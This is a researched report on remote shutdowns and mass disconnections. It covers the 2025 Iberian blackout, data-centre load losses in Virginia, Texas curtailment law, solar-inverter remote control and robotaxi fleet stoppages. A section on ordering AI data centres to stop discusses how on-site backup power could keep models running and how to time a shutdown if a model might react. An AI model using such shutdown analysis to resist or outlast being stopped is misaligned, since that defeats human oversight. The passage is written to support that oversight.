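A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, carried out the main investigation. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's media briefing, describes how Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left only a small margin before generators disconnected to protect themselves. Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. When a solar farm cut its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, which raised the voltage.

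The voltage began to vary noticeably at about 10:30 that morning. In the half hour before the collapse, power twice started to swing back and forth across the European grid. Spanish and French operators calmed these swings with an agreed procedure, but it also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage.

Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and would have helped. Operators had disconnected some of them when the voltage dipped during the swings. Staff had to reconnect them manually, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected. The rest followed too slowly to matter, because the collapse took about half a minute:

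- **12:32:57.** Wind and solar plants around Granada disconnected, removing 355 megawatts.
- **12:33:16.** Solar plants around Badajoz disconnected, removing 727 megawatts.
- **12:33:17.** Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar power disconnected in five provinces.
- **12:33:19.** The frequency was falling, and the peninsula's generators lost step with those in the rest of Europe.
- **12:33:21.** The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected.
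- **12:33:30.** The collapse was complete, according to the Spanish government's timeline in Industrial News' *Iberia blackout caused by ‘overvoltage’ and ‘chain reaction’ says Spain*.

The first three losses totaled about 2,010 megawatts. According to Digital Substation, 25,638 megawatts of Spanish demand went unserved, so less than a tenth of the supply had been lost when the cascade took hold. Each generator that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and triggered the next generator's relay. In Britain, relays had also disconnected healthy generators to protect them and worsened the grid's condition, but load shedding there could stop the cascade.

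### Why cutting demand didn't help

Spain and Portugal also had load shedding, which began disconnecting customers as the frequency fell. The frequency dropped to 48 Hz, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do and do not know about the blackout*. ENTSO-E's panel found that the load-shedding systems operated correctly but couldn't stop the blackout, because overvoltage caused it.

In those seconds, the low frequency and the high voltage required opposite actions. The low frequency meant that demand was too high for the remaining generators, so customers had to be disconnected. But disconnecting customers reduces the current in the lines, which then absorb less reactive power, and stops the customers' motors, which also absorb it. Both effects raise the voltage, which can disconnect more generators and lower the frequency again. It is hard to tell how much load shedding accelerated the Iberian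 collapse, because so much happened in the same few seconds, but load shedding could not have stopped the collapse. The same physics makes it a problem when data centres disconnect from a grid all at once.

More inertia wouldn't have prevented the blackout either. UKERC quotes the panel's finding that Iberia would have lost synchronism with the European grid "even with significantly higher inertia values". This bears on the argument over renewable energy, because many people blamed the blackout on a lack of the large spinning generators that provide inertia. But those generators can also control voltage, and Spain was short of voltage control.

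ENTSO-E recommends that defence plans respond to fast changes in voltage as well as frequency, and that generators actively control voltage. UKERC says that renewable plants can do this, but Spain had not required them to.

### The argument over responsibility

The panel declined to assign blame, though others have been more willing to. Its co-leader Klaus Kaschnitz said there was no single culprit and that finding one had not been the panel's task, according to El Ideal Gallego's *Expertos europeos ratifican que el apagón fue causado por múltiples factores* (2026).

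The large Spanish electricity companies blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. According to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Marina Serrano, the president of their association, said that Red Eléctrica ignored repeated warnings about voltage control and ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from generators that spin in step with the grid. EPRI, an American power industry research institute, also found that the number of large synchronous generators available to control voltage was the lowest in recent years.

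PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) reported that Red Eléctrica denies any wrongdoing. According to Red Eléctrica's own analysis, which UKERC draws on, some of the fossil-fuelled power stations it had engaged to control the voltage failed to do so adequately. ENTSO-E supports part of this account. It found that some conventional generators didn't meet the requirements for absorbing reactive power, and that many generators had protection settings that broke the rules or didn't suit the grid's needs. But the rules for conventional generators didn't specify how quickly they had to respond, and falling short had no financial consequence.

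Both accounts could be true. Red Eléctrica may have scheduled too few power stations for voltage control, and the ones it did schedule may have done too little. The rules allowed both. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had asked to change the requirements for renewable plants and was still waiting for regulatory approval. So probably no single company caused the blackout on its own, even if some turn out to have broken the law.

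Missing evidence will make individual blame harder to prove. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it couldn't find out why some generators had disconnected early because their owners had no fault recordings to provide.

The CNMC, Spain's markets and competition regulator, is responsible for deciding the legal question. It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and is leaving Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). The CNMC has some involvement in the matter itself, since it had confirmed that voltages as high as 435 kilovolts could occasionally occur.

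### Islanding and black start

During the Iberian blackout, relays disconnected the lines to France. A small area on the French side briefly lost power, but the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. Engineers can also plan such a split, which they call controlled islanding. They choose in advance where to divide a failing grid, so that each part, or island, has enough generation for its own customers and a fault in one can't spread to the others.

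The same formula helps show whether an island can survive. ENTSO-E's *Project Inertia Phase II First Report* (2023) studied possible splits of the European grid and checked whether the frequency in each part would change faster than 1 Hz per second or leave the range from 47.5 to 51.5 Hz. If an island stores 20 gigawatt-seconds, a tenth as much as the grid in the earlier example, and was importing 1,000 megawatts before the split, its frequency starts to fall at 1.25 Hz per second. At that rate, it would reach 47.5 Hz in two seconds, so the island needs load shedding almost immediately. National Grid ESO says the British load-shedding scheme is also meant for this situation.

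Islanding would probably not have saved south-western Spain, because the high voltage was there and would have remained within the region's own island. An early enough split might have saved other regions. But the operators had only 19 seconds between the first large disconnection and the second, and they would have had to recognise a kind of blackout that Europe had never had.

If a grid collapses completely, operators restart it with a procedure called a black start. A few power stations can start without electricity from outside, using batteries or a small generator. Each supplies a nearby part of the grid, called an island, and operators add other power stations and customers step by step. They can't add too many customers at once, because the frequency would fall, and they can't connect long lines with little load, because the voltage would rise. When two islands are stable and synchronized,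 operators join them.

In Spain, eight of these islands were running by 15:30, three hours after the collapse, according to Power Peak Digest. Some of the first attempts at a black start had failed, and certain lines kept tripping. Operators restored the Portuguese transmission grid by 00:22 the next morning, about 12 hours after the collapse, and the Spanish one by 04:00, after about 16 hours. Britain had needed 45 minutes to recover after disconnecting a small share of its demand. Operators who also lose their computers may have to do some of the restoration by hand, as in Ukraine in 2015.

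ENTSO-E's panel credited the recovery to thorough procedures and the efforts of everyone involved. In October 2026, however, the CNMC faulted Red Eléctrica's coordination and called for firmer control over the power stations that restart the grid (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). It also warned that Spain had never fully tested its restoration process. Operators can test a single power station's black start on an ordinary day, but not whether all the islands will reconnect.

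## Switching off many devices at once: data centres and solar inverters

Load shedding helps a grid that is short of power, but if the same demand disappears while the grid is in balance, frequency and voltage rise. One office disconnecting makes no measurable difference, but thousands of devices with similar settings can endanger the grid because they react to the same event within seconds of each other and nobody has planned for their combined effect.

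Data centres take demand off the grid when they disconnect. Solar inverters, which feed power from solar panels into the grid, take away supply.

### Virginia, 10 July 2024

At about 7 p.m., a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line near the large cluster of data centres in northern Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review* describes what happened next. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes reliability rules for power grids in the United States and Canada.

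The line's switches correctly disconnected it and then tried to reconnect it, as they would after a temporary fault such as a lightning strike. This fault was permanent, so every attempt caused another short circuit. The area had six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted less than a tenth of a second and reduced the local voltage to between 25% and 40% of normal.

Computers can't tolerate dips like that, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies, which instantly provide power from batteries or a flywheel and can carry the load until a diesel generator starts. Ordinary battery systems return the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Flywheel systems start their diesel engine at once, and staff typically have to switch the load back by hand. Some data centres also count the dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, the site runs on backup power until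 someone switches it back manually.

The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid with it. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand in total, all from data centres, and the utility disconnected none of it. Blunt and Hiller (2026) report in the Wall Street Journal article *A New Threat to Power Grids* that about 70 data centres were involved.

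The frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage peaked at 7% above normal, and operators brought it down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which supply reactive power. NERC considered neither rise dangerous. But the grid's operators had not expected the loss, and most of the demand did not return to the grid for hours.

Counting to three is sensible for a single data centre, since repeated dips may mean that an outage is coming, and it is also sensible for a utility to reconnect a line automatically. The combination caused the trouble, much as Perrow's account of complex interactions would predict. The data centres' owners also had little reason to notice, because their backup systems had done their job and, as Power Magazine points out, the grid disturbance doesn't appear as a problem in a data centre's own event log.

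### From 1,500 to 3,800 megawatts

It happened again on 17 February 2025, when a high-voltage line malfunctioned and about 40 Virginia data centres switched to backup power. PJM, which operates the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., estimates that loss at about 1,500 megawatts too.

In September 2025, NERC (2026) sent the industry an alert with recommended practices for connecting and studying large loads. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*, NERC looked at about 33,300 megawatts of operating data centres in the replies, and grid models could not predict how 77% of that load would behave in a disturbance. NERC (2026) also reviewed cryptocurrency mines that cut their consumption when the voltage dips.

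NERC issued a stronger alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), on 4 May 2026. It lists seven things for grid companies to do, such as finding out how each computing site's protection is set and how fast its demand can rise or fall. Grid companies had to report their progress by 3 August but faced no penalty for doing nothing.

The largest event so far came twelve days before that deadline. At 07:56 on 22 July 2026, part of a conductor pulled loose on another 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a PJM presentation, includes preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility. The line's protection again worked as designed, and 2,970 megawatts of data centres moved to backup power while the switches were trying to reconnect the line. Losing that demand raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to leave the grid about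 a minute later. PJM puts the total at roughly 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two losses.

This resembles the start of the Iberian collapse, but in Virginia the cascade ended after the second wave. Nearby power stations absorbed reactive power, some capacitor banks disconnected automatically, and operators switched on two shunt reactors within about two and a half minutes. The frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance within limits in nine minutes. The data centres were back on the grid within half an hour.

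PJM was carrying almost 100,000 megawatts of demand that morning and belongs to a much larger interconnected grid. Texas has a smaller grid that runs separately from its neighbours, so the same loss would be more serious there. ERCOT's *Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads* (2026) gives 3,200 megawatts as the most demand Texas can lose at once and still keep its frequency stable. By the formula used for the British grid, losing that much would initially raise the frequency of a 60 Hz grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds of inertia by almost half a hertz per second. ERCOT found four groups of large sites that could each exceed the limit if they ran at full approved capacity. None used that much in June 2026, but ERCOT warned that it might have to restrict them if they grew.

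Grid operators want a remedy called ride-through, which means staying connected during a brief disturbance. ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026) explains rules that took effect on 1 August 2026. The data centres they cover may not disconnect while voltage and frequency stay within set ranges. Some older sites are exempt, though ERCOT may ask them to use less power at times.

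National rules are further off. On 16 July 2026, six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards for computing sites by the end of the year. According to PJM, the first set won't include minimum ride-through requirements, which NERC is expected to add in 2027. PJM filed its own ride-through requirements with FERC in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, has asked NERC to consider what the equipment can do and not to single out one kind of customer. It has a point about equipment, since servers can't survive every dip. But a site can protect its servers with batteries for a fraction of a second and then return to the grid, as many already do.

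### Ordering AI data centres to stop

If a government ordered utilities to stop a group of AI data centres immediately by opening the circuit breakers that connect them to the grid, the effect on the grid would be like that of the unintentional Virginia events.

Opening the breaker might not stop the AI, either. Data centres have batteries and generators to keep their computers running when grid power fails, and the equipment in Virginia was there for that purpose. The site would be disconnected from the grid, but the models would keep running until the fuel ran out. To stop them sooner by cutting power, someone would also have to shut down the generators and batteries on site.

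An order to stop the computation acts on the models directly. The company ends the jobs, and the computers running them sit idle while the cooling and the building's other systems keep their power. Other customers' work can continue. However, the order works only if the company cooperates and its control software still works. An outsider can't easily check that the right jobs have ended, although a large fall in the site's electricity use would be some evidence.

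Stopping the computation can disturb the grid too, because a site that goes idle in a second drops most of its demand just as quickly. Either kind of order therefore has to account for how much demand it would remove. According to Dominion's figures in Wharton's presentation, the two main clusters in northern Virginia have peaked at about 4,250 and 2,190 megawatts, though not necessarily at the same time. An order covering both at their peaks would remove about 6,400 megawatts, well beyond anything PJM has experienced.

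The ramp rate, or how many megawatts are switched off per minute, matters just as much. A 1,000-megawatt site that cut its demand by 50 megawatts a minute would take 20 minutes to stop, and power stations could reduce their output to match. In July 2026, PJM handled a loss of 3,800 megawatts of demand in nine minutes without warning. That suggests a large grid could probably absorb a planned shutdown of that size over 15 minutes, if operators also managed the local voltage. If the order is urgent, 15 minutes may be too long, and the authorities would have to weigh what the AI might do in that time against the risk that a faster shutdown would cause a blackout.

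Even a few minutes' notice reduces that risk, because a grid operator can turn down generators and prepare the equipment that lowers voltage. An authority that feared a reaction from the company or its models could warn the grid operator without warning the data centre. NERC wants grid operators to have direct communication with computing sites and to send them instructions in an emergency, which would also be useful for an AI shutdown. The restart also needs a ramp rate. After the 2024 event, NERC warned that a large block of demand could cause further problems if it returned in an uncontrolled way.

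A breaker also disconnects every tenant it supplies, not just the one running the model. NERC's draft definition of a computing site covers AI, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary software services, and one building may house all of them. Dominion says the two Virginia clusters handle 70% of the world's internet traffic. That figure is hard to verify, but even a much smaller share would include companies and public services unrelated to the model.

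All this favours a controlled stop before any power cut, as in a category 1 stop for machines. The company would inform the grid operator and end the computation in steps. Opening the breakers and shutting down the backup supply would be the second stage, or the fallback if the company couldn't or wouldn't comply.

### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas has passed a law that lets someone outside the company that runs a data centre disconnect it from the grid. The law took effect on 20 June 2025, according to Balch & Bingham's *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT* (2025), a law firm's summary. It is meant to protect the grid from shortages and does not address how AI models behave.

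The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* provides three ways to reduce a large customer's demand.

The rule closest to a kill switch applies during firm load shed, when a shortage forces utilities to disconnect customers who normally have guaranteed service. Utilities must have a procedure for curtailing customers on the high-voltage network, and any equipment the procedure requires must be in place before the customer connects. The utility must coordinate with the customer where feasible, but the customer has no veto. The rule covers only sites connected after 31 December 2025, and it exempts certain critical industrial customers and natural gas facilities.

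ERCOT can also act before it reaches that point. Some sites of 75 megawatts or more have backup generators that can supply at least half their demand. Once ERCOT has used almost all the reserves available on the market, it can have the utility order these sites to start their generators or cut their consumption.

The third way is a paid service. Companies can offer to reduce their demand in an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. They must then keep it reduced until the emergency ends or the demand can return safely.

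This is far from an AI off switch, because data centres can choose between generators and curtailment. A data centre with enough backup power can comply fully and keep every model running. That still relieves the grid, because the data centre stops drawing electricity from it. A law meant to stop a model would have to forbid using backup power to keep the computation going.

Still, the Texas law specifies several things that proposals for AI off switches often leave vague: who gives the order, who carries it out, what has to happen first and which customers are exempt. It also requires companies to disclose their backup generators, which anyone trying to shut down a site would need to know about. The state's utility commission adopted interconnection standards for data centres in September 2026. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reported that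 the commission had dropped a non-refundable fee and extended some deadlines after its first proposal.

PJM, whose grid spans 13 states, has found it much harder to get similar powers. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* described PJM's plan to curtail new sites of 50 megawatts or more before households if the sites hadn't secured their own supply. PJM said it had no authority to cut off an individual site and would depend on utilities and state governments to do so. On 9 October 2026, FERC approved a register of large sites but rejected the curtailment plan. According to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers 'Maximum Gen Alert'*, FERC found that the plan would intrude on the states' control of retail rates and appeared to discriminate against large customers.

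### The inverter maker's connection

The data centres in Virginia disconnected without an order from anyone, because their settings were similar. Many solar inverters can also receive orders, which may come from the manufacturer.

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid uses. Most new ones connect to the internet, often through a server run by the maker. This lets the owner see how much electricity the panels produce, and lets the maker find faults and update the software without sending a technician. But anyone who can change an inverter's software or settings through this connection can usually also switch it off.

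If one house's solar panels stop, the house draws a few kilowatts from the grid, which hardly matters to anyone else. But if one company's server can reach 600,000 houses with 5-kilowatt inverters, a single command could remove 3,000 megawatts of supply on a sunny afternoon. Power stations of that size have control rooms, guards and a grid operator who watches them constantly, while the houses have no such protection and their owners may not know that the command is possible.

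In November 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the inverters had been disabled from China and connected the incident to a commercial dispute between Deye and Sol-Ark, an American inverter supplier. Sol-Ark said it had no control over inverters sold under other brands, and Deye did not respond to Reuters. Reuters couldn't establish how many inverters had stopped or whether any grid was affected, so the incident provides little evidence about the danger to a grid. It does show that a decision made in another country can disable equipment already in people's homes, even for reasons unrelated to safety or war.

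In the same Reuters article, two unnamed people said that American experts had taken apart Chinese-made inverters and found communication devices that the product documents didn't mention. One of them said that some batteries contained such devices too, including cellular radios. An undocumented radio could bypass the firewall that a utility uses to block outside commands. But the sources didn't name the manufacturers, so no particular company could confirm or deny the finding, and Reuters could not determine how many devices the experts had examined. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it called a distortion of China's achievements in infrastructure. The US Department of Energy said that such functions might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know what their equipment could do. Without a published examination of the hardware, the claim remains unproven.

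The inverters' documented connections are dangerous enough, even without secret radios. The consultancy DNV studied them in 2025 for SolarPower Europe, the solar industry's trade association. It estimated that an attacker who controlled 3 gigawatts of generating capacity could seriously affect the European grid, and found that more than a dozen manufacturers, both Western and Chinese, each had well over that amount installed. Continental Europe sizes its fastest reserves for a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. The Iberian collapse began with the loss of about 2 gigawatts when the voltage there was already dangerously high, so whether a loss is safe depends on the condition of the grid as well as the amount lost.

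DNV estimated the threshold by modelling, and reaching it would take more than a large market share, because some inverters are offline, some owners have blocked remote control, and panels produce nothing at night. Still, a trade association has little reason to exaggerate the dangers of its members' products, which makes the finding more credible.

### Poland, 29 December 2025

Attackers targeted many small power plants in Poland at once during a spell of snow and cold just before New Year. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national team that responds to computer attacks, describes coordinated attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska says the attacks were purely destructive in purpose. In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also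 targeted a second heat and power plant.

The attacks disrupted communications, but electricity generation and heat supply continued, according to *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026). CERT Polska attributed the attacks to a group linked to Russia's FSB security service.

The wind and solar farms evidently didn't need a working connection to keep generating. If they had been built to stop whenever the link failed, as the European Union requires of some remote-controlled machinery, cutting communications to all of them would have switched them off together. The drawback of letting them generate without a connection is that operators who lose contact with a wind farm can't stop it remotely, which could have been the bigger problem on a day with too much power on the grid.

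### Limiting what one switch can reach

A remote off switch becomes more useful to its owner, and to anyone who steals it, as it reaches more devices, even if the owner is honest and the switch exists for safety. The equipment that Texas utilities install to curtail data centres could cause an event like the one in Virginia if the wrong person used it on several sites at once. A single national switch for AI data centres would be an even more attractive target.

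Device makers can put limits on each device that no remote command can override. An inverter might be built to reduce its output by no more than 10% a minute unless its own sensors detect a fault. With 3,000 megawatts of such inverters, a malicious command would remove at most 300 megawatts in the first minute, which gives reserves and operators time to respond. A remote software update that could rewrite the limit would leave the grid as exposed as before, so the limit has to be stored in a separate part of the device that remote updates can't change, or be changeable only by someone on site.

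Staggering works in a similar way. If each device waits a random time of up to ten minutes before switching off, the same 3,000 megawatts go offline at about 5 megawatts a second. Random delays also help with restarts, and they do almost no harm when the command is routine. But a device that is on fire should switch off immediately, so a local emergency stop has to skip the delay.

Delays don't suit data centres protecting their servers from a voltage dip, because the servers need backup power within milliseconds. Instead, different sites could count different numbers of dips before leaving the grid, and return automatically once the voltage is steady. Utilities can also change how often their lines try to reconnect. NERC recommends that they consider the possible loss of demand when they set this up, because in 2024 the repeated attempts pushed the counters to three.

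In November 2024, Lithuania's parliament passed a law barring Chinese manufacturers from remotely controlling solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. Owners can keep a Chinese inverter if the maker can't operate it from abroad. The law addresses foreign pressure and gives Lithuanian courts authority over whoever sends the commands. It does less to stop attackers from stealing control, because a Lithuanian server that controls thousands of inverters is still worth attacking. The threshold also excludes ordinary rooftop systems, which are each well below 100 kilowatts but can together supply a lot of power.

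A cap on how much any one party or event can disconnect would deal with domestic and foreign switches alike. Texas is moving towards such a cap for data centres. Since February 2026, a planned large site has needed a stability study before connecting. If the study shows that a disturbance could make more than 3,200 megawatts of demand disappear at once, ERCOT lets the site connect only under an operating limit. No comparable cap applies to the inverters that one manufacturer's server can reach, even though a grid needs protection from a sudden loss of supply as much as from a sudden loss of demand.

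## Driverless cars that stop in the road

Unlike a solar inverter that switches off, a driverless car that stops in the road can block other vehicles, including ambulances. Companies that run driverless taxis, or robotaxis, therefore have to decide where a car should stop as well as when, and what to do if a hundred of them stop on the same evening.

### Where a car may stop

A driverless car's closest equivalent to a safe state is the minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, the engineering association SAE International's vocabulary for automated driving. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), a paper by an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, restates the definition as a condition to which a person or the automated system may bring the vehicle, when it can't or shouldn't complete its trip, to reduce the risk of a crash.

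The term "minimal risk condition" is a little misleading. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that it only means a stable, stopped condition. Stopping can be less risky than driving on, but the remaining risk can still be far from minimal.

J3016 also sorts automated vehicles into levels. At level 3, a person in the car has to be ready to take over. According to SAE's notes, reproduced by Connected Automated Driving, a level 3 car may be able to stop by itself where there is a clear shoulder but not elsewhere. Robotaxis are level 4 and have no driver to fall back on, so they have to reach the minimal risk condition on their own.

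Engineers usually give the car three options, starting with the least disruptive:

1. **Continue with limits.** The car drives more slowly or avoids certain roads until it can end the trip somewhere suitable. It hasn't reached a minimal risk condition yet, because it is still moving.
2. **Pull over.** The car leaves the traffic and stops on the shoulder or at the kerb.
3. **Stop in the lane.** The car brakes where it is and switches on its hazard lights.

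Whether a driverless car stops at once or pulls over first depends on the fault and the road. According to *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor might have to stop immediately.

To pull over after a fault, a car needs its steering, brakes and sensors to keep working for at least another minute. Stopping in the lane requires much less. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) classes a straight stop and an in-lane stop as the two simplest manoeuvres. The cars with the worst faults therefore tend to stop in the road, where they block traffic.

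### What remote staff can do

Robotaxi companies also employ people who can help a car remotely. At Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, these people mostly answer questions. For example, if the software can't tell whether a lane is closed, a remote worker can look at the camera images and reply, but the software still does the driving.

Remote staff can't be expected to brake for the car in an emergency. Five seconds is little time for someone to open a video link and understand what it shows, and a car at 100 km/h travels almost 140 metres in that time. Remote staff also need a working mobile connection, and there are far fewer staff than cars. They are useful when a car has already stopped safely and can wait, so they depend on the car's software to recognise that it needs help.

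### Cruise, 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., a robotaxi with no one on board was driving through an intersection in central San Francisco. It belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. A human driver in the next lane hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of the robotaxi, and the driver fled.

In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released two reports that it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman recommends assuming that both put Cruise in the best possible light. With times counted from the robotaxi's impact, they give this sequence:

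- **0 seconds.** The robotaxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). It had begun to brake a quarter of a second earlier.
- **0.23 seconds.** Its left front wheel ran over her.
- **1.78 seconds.** It came to a stop.
- **1.83 seconds.** It began to move again, in order to pull over.
- **Within 5 seconds.** Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car, which was already moving.
- **5.8 seconds.** The software registered that one wheel was turning differently from the others, and ordered a stop.
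- **8.8 seconds.** The car stopped for good, with the pedestrian still underneath.

It had dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h). Koopman says this undoubtedly made her injuries much worse.

Exponent traced the second movement to a misclassification. Just before the impact, the sensors that the collision software relied on could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software recorded a side impact although she had been in front of the car. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay there after a frontal impact, but to stop in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrong, so it moved forward to look for a better place to stop.

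Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the narrow sense. It concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but that an alert one would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. The car stopped dragging the pedestrian because of a much simpler form of monitoring, which compared wheel speeds. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

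The robotaxi restarted itself after a twentieth of a second, whereas a factory machine that followed ISO's rule for emergency stops would have stayed still until a person reset it. Koopman recommends a similar rule for cars, under which a car that has been in a collision would wait briefly for remote staff and would not move until the position of every pedestrian is clear. The delay would block traffic, and he suspects that public anger about blocked traffic influenced the design. In August 2023, a line of stalled Cruise cars had clogged streets in the city's North Beach district.

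The remote link was useful once the car was still. Firefighters used it to ask the staff in Arizona to keep the car where it was while they freed the pedestrian. But a bystander had called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise had done so.

### Taking Cruise off the road

Cruise's other cars kept driving for about three weeks. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the company's permit for driverless operation, effective immediately. The DMV accused Cruise of not disclosing that the car had moved again and dragged the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise had tried to show regulators the full video, but internet connections kept failing, and that Cruise had relied on the regulators to notice the dragging themselves. It found no proof of intent to mislead but called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound".

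Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes an update that would have kept the car stationary, and estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is rare for one car, but a fleet that drove 100 million miles with the same fault could be expected to have one to ten such collisions. The company never recovered and eventually closed its robotaxi service.

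The permit suspension was a safe kill switch, though slow to arrive. It ended the service without stopping any car in the middle of a street, and it still allowed Cruise to test with a human driver at the wheel.

### Waymo, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo's Bay Area fleet had more than 800 cars.

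According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars are programmed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote worker that it may go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and says they had worked in smaller outages. In this outage, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

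A small overload is enough to cause this. Suppose 20 remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day they receive 30 a minute, and hardly any cars wait. If an outage raises that to 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait five minutes for an answer. Each waiting car may be blocking an intersection, which delays other cars and makes the situation harder for the remote workers to judge.

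Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, but it doesn't say how many they failed to cross promptly. GSMinfo's *Погасли светофоры — и роботакси замерли* summarises an investigation of public records by the American magazine Fast Company. According to that summary, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times, people had to remove about 60 of them by hand, and one delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Ordinary congestion may have caused some of the stops, so the total isn't an exact count of the software's failures.

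The city had to ask Waymo to stop the fleet because it couldn't do so itself. The San Francisco Chronicle obtained the text messages between Mayor Daniel Lurie and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, and Mass Transit (2026) republished its story. At 4 p.m. Waymo told the newspaper that its cars were still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m. Lurie wrote that one of them was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but the messages suggest that Lurie didn't learn this right away. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana wrote that the locations Lurie had reported were clear and apologised for the "disconnect". GSMinfo reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the phone with the company.

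Once Waymo decided to stop, it ended trips, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. This staged shutdown resembles the category 1 stop of a factory machine, and it is probably the best way to withdraw a fleet if the cars can still drive and receive instructions.

Waymo then gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for firefighters and police. The software change should shorten the queue, but it removes some of the human checks that Waymo had once thought prudent. If a removed check would have caught a mistake, the car will now drive into the intersection. Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre carried a similar risk, since it too was meant to keep a car from blocking traffic.

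California's two robotaxi regulators, the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission, said they were looking into the outage. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the DMV was also drafting standards for remote drivers. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman wants companies to prove that their cars can handle an earthquake.

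### Baidu, 31 March 2026

Three months later, a larger group of robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, in central China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reported that police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about cars blocking the roads. A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, according to GDN Online.

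Many of the cars stopped without pulling over. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) described some in the middle lane of ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into the traffic. Gioino (2026) reported that people were stuck for up to two hours. Police said everyone got out safely and nobody was hurt.

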